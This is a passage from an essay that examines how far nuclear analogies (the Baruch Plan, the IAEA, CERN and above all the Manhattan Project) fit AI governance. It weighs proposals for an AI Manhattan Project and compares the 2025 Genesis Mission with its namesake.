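AI's inputs are also harder to withhold than uranium, even though one company, TSMC, dominates the production of advanced chips and relies on machines from a single supplier, ASML. AI Frontiers points to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls. Hatz notes two more differences that researchers on chip controls acknowledge. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and the release of a trained model has no nuclear equivalent, since a stolen model, unlike a stolen warhead, can be copied.

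Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments build and guard nuclear weapons. Hatz cites works that stress this contrast, including Vermeer's 2024 study of historical analogues, written for the US research organisation RAND. A government that signs an AI treaty would first have to control its own companies. McNamara expects the US government to hesitate because strict rules might end the country's lead.

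Finally, AI and its strategic effects develop gradually, with no equivalent of a first nuclear test. A state either has a working bomb or it doesn't, so the NPT could define a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1967. Any threshold in an AI treaty would have to be a proxy, and could go out of date as the supercomputer limits did. Perry World House's contributors also consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

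Hatz replies that these critics overlook how researchers mostly use the analogy. On this view, even learning that a nuclear policy won't work for AI is useful. The reply is most convincing when researchers borrow concepts from nuclear history. For example, Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the nuclear security dilemma with features of patent races. In that model, investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The researchers got this result by taking one part of the nuclear case and changing the rest.

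The reply also works for policy imagination, though a bold idea won't necessarily succeed just because leaders once considered it. It is weaker for warnings, because a nuclear failure is a warning for AI only if its causes are present today. Some similarity therefore matters, even if it is political rather than technical. The reply also gives little help to people who want to copy a nuclear institution, and Hatz acknowledges that many policy proposals aim to do this.

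### What comes with a borrowed institution

In June 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would have put the raw materials for atomic energy under an international authority with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Such a plan would normally have seemed naive, but Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews, find that the atomic bomb and the sense of crisis led people to take radical ideas seriously between 1944 and 1951.

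Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had none yet, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to resist any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tensions, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, so a fairer offer might have failed too.

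Reviving the plan for AI means accepting its assumptions. The plan depended on a scarce material that every dangerous project required, and on a workable line between dangerous and peaceful activities. Chips only partly meet the first condition, and the second is hard to meet because the same chips can train a medical model or a weapon. The plan also required the weaker side to accept controls before the stronger side disarmed. McNamara suggests starting smaller, with a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a limited concession and invites the other to match it. Neither side would have to accept permanent inferiority at the outset.

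The NPT did better than the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute this to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability and their shared interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. They see no comparable understanding between the major powers on AI.

The IAEA is a more popular model. Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounts that OpenAI's founders called for something like it in 2023 and that the UN secretary-general supported the idea. The agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert material to weapons. Those checks require material that inspectors can measure and governments that let them in. Critics in Hatz's review doubt that inspectors could keep up with software that changes quickly and spreads easily. They add that the world has no consensus on AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima, and that the IAEA itself has struggled with enforcement.

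Baker, another researcher in the review, thinks verification could be manageable if it concentrates on chips and if governments develop the methods early. That is plausible, but an agency that monitors chips would mostly check who has computing power and how much they use, and would learn much less about what their models can do. People who invoke the IAEA also tend to picture it as it is now, but it opened in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT gave it its main inspection role. Founding an agency for AI would not by itself make states willing to accept inspections.

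CERN rests on nearly opposite assumptions. Its member states pooled money for equipment that none could easily afford alone, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Publishing the results of advanced AI research could spread the capabilities that an "IAEA for AI" would try to contain. CERN's membership model might not suit AI either. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues that a UN laboratory makes less sense when a few countries and companies hold most of the capability. It suggests two alternatives that might do better, though both would leave out most of the world: a group of like-minded, technologically advanced states, or a consortium of companies and research institutes with government funding.

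Maas and Villalobos take a more useful approach in LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies. They sort institutions by function into seven models, including enforcement of restrictions, joint research, emergency response and distribution of benefits. They also list 24 promising but rarely discussed precedents alongside 35 familiar ones.

They warn that proposals based on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much global governance has changed, since states now tend to extend or adapt existing rules instead of founding new bodies. A precedent may also depend on groundwork that AI lacks. One critic they cite notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, another popular model, followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments.

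Maas still starts from functions in the 2025 book, where he describes a wider range of them than the IAEA model covers. According to Rayón-Viña, he expects many overlapping institutions and thinks they would adapt to AI better than a single central one. Starting from functions makes a proposal's assumptions easier to check, though the political obstacles remain. Someone who proposes an inspectorate has to explain what the inspectors would measure and why states would admit them, questions that are easy to skip when proposing an "IAEA for AI".

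## What the Manhattan Project comparison brings with it

People who want an AI Manhattan Project take as their model the programme that created nuclear weapons, while those who want an "IAEA for AI" choose an institution meant partly to contain them. The United States put the Manhattan Project under an army general, Leslie Groves, in 1942, hoping to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Within three years it had two working designs, one using uranium and the other plutonium, and in August 1945 it dropped one of each on Japan.

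Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but a badly run, poorly funded committee held up progress for about three years, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. After leaders committed to a bomb, spending rose from $15 million over three years to $1.8 billion over the next three. At its peak the programme employed about one in a thousand Americans. Managers tried in parallel several methods of separating uranium, to improve the odds that one would work, and spent about 60% of the budget on separation.

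Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, put peak spending on the Manhattan Project at about 0.4% of GDP, while Ord puts it at about 0.05%. Ord's own total of $1.8 billion fits the higher figure better. Spread over three years, it averages nearly 0.3% of US GDP, which was then a little over $200 billion a year.

Most of Congress knew nothing about the bomb, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. In *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the programme needed this secrecy because it was a huge gamble that could not have survived outside scrutiny. Its planners estimated that it would cost $400 million, but it cost $2 billion. He also finds public calls for a new Manhattan Project self-contradictory, since Groves would have tried to censor any public call for the first one.

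### Calls for an AI version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a government AGI project in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading AI companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option.

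In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

President Trump used the comparison a year later for a rather different purpose. His executive order of 24 November 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission*, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy programme that gives scientists AI models, supercomputers and federal data. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which doesn't require AGI.

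By late 2026 the Genesis Mission was well under way. In July, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026), and the Department of Energy announced its first 278 projects. Another round in October brought the first-year total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new awards cover subjects such as fusion energy, enzyme design and particle physics.

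### When a crash programme could work

Maas and John-Clark Levin wrote about the Manhattan Project in a 2020 paper. They ask how anyone could tell when AGI research had reached the point where a vast sum of money would quickly produce AGI.

They call that stage the "runway". It depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not have had an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 scientists had a list of engineering problems, and money could speed up work on each of them.

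In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AGI research had probably not reached the runway, but they allowed that it might have, or that a single cheap discovery might produce AGI with no runway at all. Governments can misjudge whether research has reached the runway, as Levin and Maas thought DARPA did in 1983, when it began its programme for "machines that think" with only a primitive idea of what the goal would require.

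Martin and Halina rejected the comparison in their 2019 paper, *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They argued that by 1942 physicists had done the hard scientific work and the technical goal was clear. Many of the world's experts had fled to the United States, where the government could direct them to one task. The government also had an unprecedented budget and urgently feared a Nazi bomb. Martin and Halina thought none of this properly applied to AI.

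Levin and Maas reply that such differences need not last, and at least one has already disappeared. They estimated that a project on the Manhattan scale would cost about $80 billion a year, which they considered beyond the private sector's means. Several technology companies now each invest more than that a year, largely in data centres. But researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI, so the goal is much less clear than building the bomb was.

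For Levin and Maas, the essential similarities would be massive funding and strategic urgency. They say an AGI project wouldn't need to gather its scientists at a remote site and could work through private companies spread across the country. People who use the comparison often add other features, usually secrecy, state control and a race.

### Secrecy

The history offers some support for secrecy. In early 1939 Szilard asked other physicists not to publish evidence that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. A French team published anyway, in March and April. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and the war office began a nuclear project. Ord thinks nobody could have contained the news by then.

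Later secrecy worked less well, and Soviet spies learned a great deal from the American and British programmes. Hatz reports that Ord sees this as a warning to anyone who wants to leave AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety.

Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation requires. Ord gives an example of how much it can matter when information doesn't reach the right people. In 1941 Britain sent the United States a report of its latest work on the bomb, and the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The scientists learned of the report only when a physicist from the British programme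 flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

Aschenbrenner's best argument for secrecy concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. He thinks China could steal them from today's companies, and that no private firm could stop a determined state without help from US intelligence agencies. The bomb comparison arguably understates this danger. After stealing designs, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build factories, and it didn't test a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals model weights has the finished system and needs only the chips to run it.

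A company can lock up its weights and still tell regulators and the public what its models can do. The Manhattan Project comparison makes it easy to confuse protecting the weights with keeping the whole programme secret. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to hide the project from Congress, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. Levin and Maas go further and want public measures of how close AGI is, partly so that governments don't have to guess in private.

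### State control

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to be at first the world's most powerful weapon. He argues that no chief executive should command it, just as no chief executive commands nuclear missiles. Companies also have commercial reasons to rush, and he doubts that regulators could keep up once AI begins to improve itself. The companies might work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and he doesn't think the government has to own them.

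Martin and Halina see AI as more like the electrical grid because it is spread across many firms, is connected to many other technologies, and enters society piecemeal. On this view, a single government project could not contain a technology with so many civilian uses. But the grid needed regulation before it could work on a large scale, so the comparison does not support leaving companies unregulated.

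Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which private firms developed after the government had built the bomb. With AI, however, the civilian uses have come first. Businesses already depend on AI models, so a government that took over the leading companies would have to decide what to do about their customers.

The argument about command is harder to dismiss, because few people would want one company to control an AI system if it were as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal. But the Manhattan Project is a poor model of accountable control. Wellerstein describes a small group that made the long-term plans with almost no outside audit and kept dissent away from people who might have cared about it. Physicists at the University of Chicago warned of an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, but the government used it anyway. Martin and Halina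 see only one strong similarity with AI, which is that the experts who build a technology may have little say in how others use it.

### Racing

In June 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale bomb programme, partly because they thought it would take too long to affect the war. The Americans didn't know this and kept racing. They continued the project after Germany surrendered and tested their first bomb two months later. Wellerstein says that a government can invest so much in such an effort that none of its leaders can ask whether to finish it.

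The Manhattan Project accepted what its scientists thought was a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The paper recommends that any government AGI project spend heavily on finding out how close its rivals are, and notes that Western observers have sometimes overestimated Chinese AI.

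The original fear was reasonable at the time, because German chemists had discovered fission and the Allies could not be sure that Germany had given up. China today is unlike Germany in 1942, because its companies plainly compete in AI. But companies competing to sell AI models is different from a state rushing to build AGI, and the commission assumes the state is doing so when it uses the phrase "racing to".

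Calling for a race could also help start one. Levin and Maas describe the runway as a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments may both start early because each reasons that the other could sprint to AGI, even if neither wants AGI for aggressive purposes and both are unsure that it is within reach. Levin and Maas suggest watching for sudden nationalist policies or opaque government funding as signs that a state thinks it has reached the runway. A rival could take an official call for a Manhattan Project as another such sign. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a US national project would probably alarm other countries, especially if its leaders described it as a Manhattan Project.

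The comparison has reached Chinese readers. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) called the Genesis Mission "the Manhattan of the AI era" in the headline of *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). The headline isn't evidence that Beijing has changed its plans.

Levin and Maas also see a danger in holding back, since an authoritarian state might sprint in secret while democracies ignored the signs. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, opposes an AI Manhattan Project and instead proposes another nuclear idea, deterrence. Each power would refrain from trying to dominate its rivals with superintelligence because it would know they could attack its AI infrastructure in response. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

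This accounts for the rival's reaction, unlike the commission's wording, but it still depends on good intelligence. A government that overestimates its rival, as the Allies overestimated Germany, might attack a data centre that poses no such threat.

### Maas's questions and the alternatives

Applying Maas's five questions about metaphors to the Manhattan Project comparison shows that it draws attention to money, speed, central direction and an enemy. It obscures the customers AI already has, the reaction of other countries and what happens after the project succeeds. It also favours defence and energy officials over consumer regulators, and makes cooperation with China look naive.

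The obvious alternative is the Apollo programme, which also cost about 0.4% of GDP at its peak. Wellerstein considers it a more realistic model in timing and cost, and more compatible with democratic institutions. Apollo was public and civilian, so comparing AI to it avoids much of the problem with secrecy. But the comparison still suggests a race, because the United States went to the Moon largely to beat the Soviet Union.

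A "Manhattan Project for AI safety" would keep the scale and urgency but aim to make AI controllable. It would need to share its results, since a safety method helps little if other developers can't use it. The test that Levin and Maas propose for AGI also applies here. Funding will lead to quick progress only if researchers can break safety into well-defined problems, and it isn't clear that they can.

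*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a national project that began as a race could switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt if its leaders decided that their strategy was too dangerous. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered, which is a reason to doubt that leaders would make that switch.

### Did the name change the policy?

If the metaphor steered policy, the Genesis Mission should resemble the programme that inspired it. In most respects it doesn't.

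| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | An atomic bomb | Double scientific productivity in a decade |
| Money | About 0.4% of GDP at its peak | Over $5 billion committed, about 0.02% of one year's GDP |
| Leader | An army general | A civilian under secretary of energy |
| Openness | Secret even from most of Congress | Public awards, with limits on classified and sensitive data |
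| Companies | Contractors that built and ran plants for the army | Partners that led 19 of the first 278 projects |

By Huxiu's count, universities led 168 of those projects and national laboratories led 87. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that spending's share of the economy would be less than a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's. Some of the money may not be new, although Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

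The idea of a race carried over most clearly from the comparison. Trump's order opens by declaring that America is in a race for global dominance in AI, before mentioning the Manhattan Project. But months earlier, his administration had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. Rivalry with China therefore explains the racing language at least as well as the metaphor does, and probably explains why the metaphor appealed to officials.

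The Department of Energy traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, a link mentioned in the order. But it also runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, so it would have been a natural choice for an AI science programme under any name.

Officials have also used more than one comparison. At the Genesis Mission's launch, the energy secretary invoked both the Manhattan Project and Apollo (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025). By June 2026, Gil was comparing AI to telescopes and microscopes in an interview (Nuwer, *Darío Gil*, 2026). The comparison to scientific instruments better describes what most of the funded projects do.

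The name may still have helped to attract money and attention, though nobody can tell how much the programme would have received without it. It has also drawn criticism. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* accuses the department of reviving an arms race built on fear and secrecy. That charge fits the 1940s project much better than it fits a public grant to study enzymes. The metaphor therefore seems mostly decorative for the Genesis Mission. It would matter more in the commission's proposed programme, whose stated purpose is to race to AGI.
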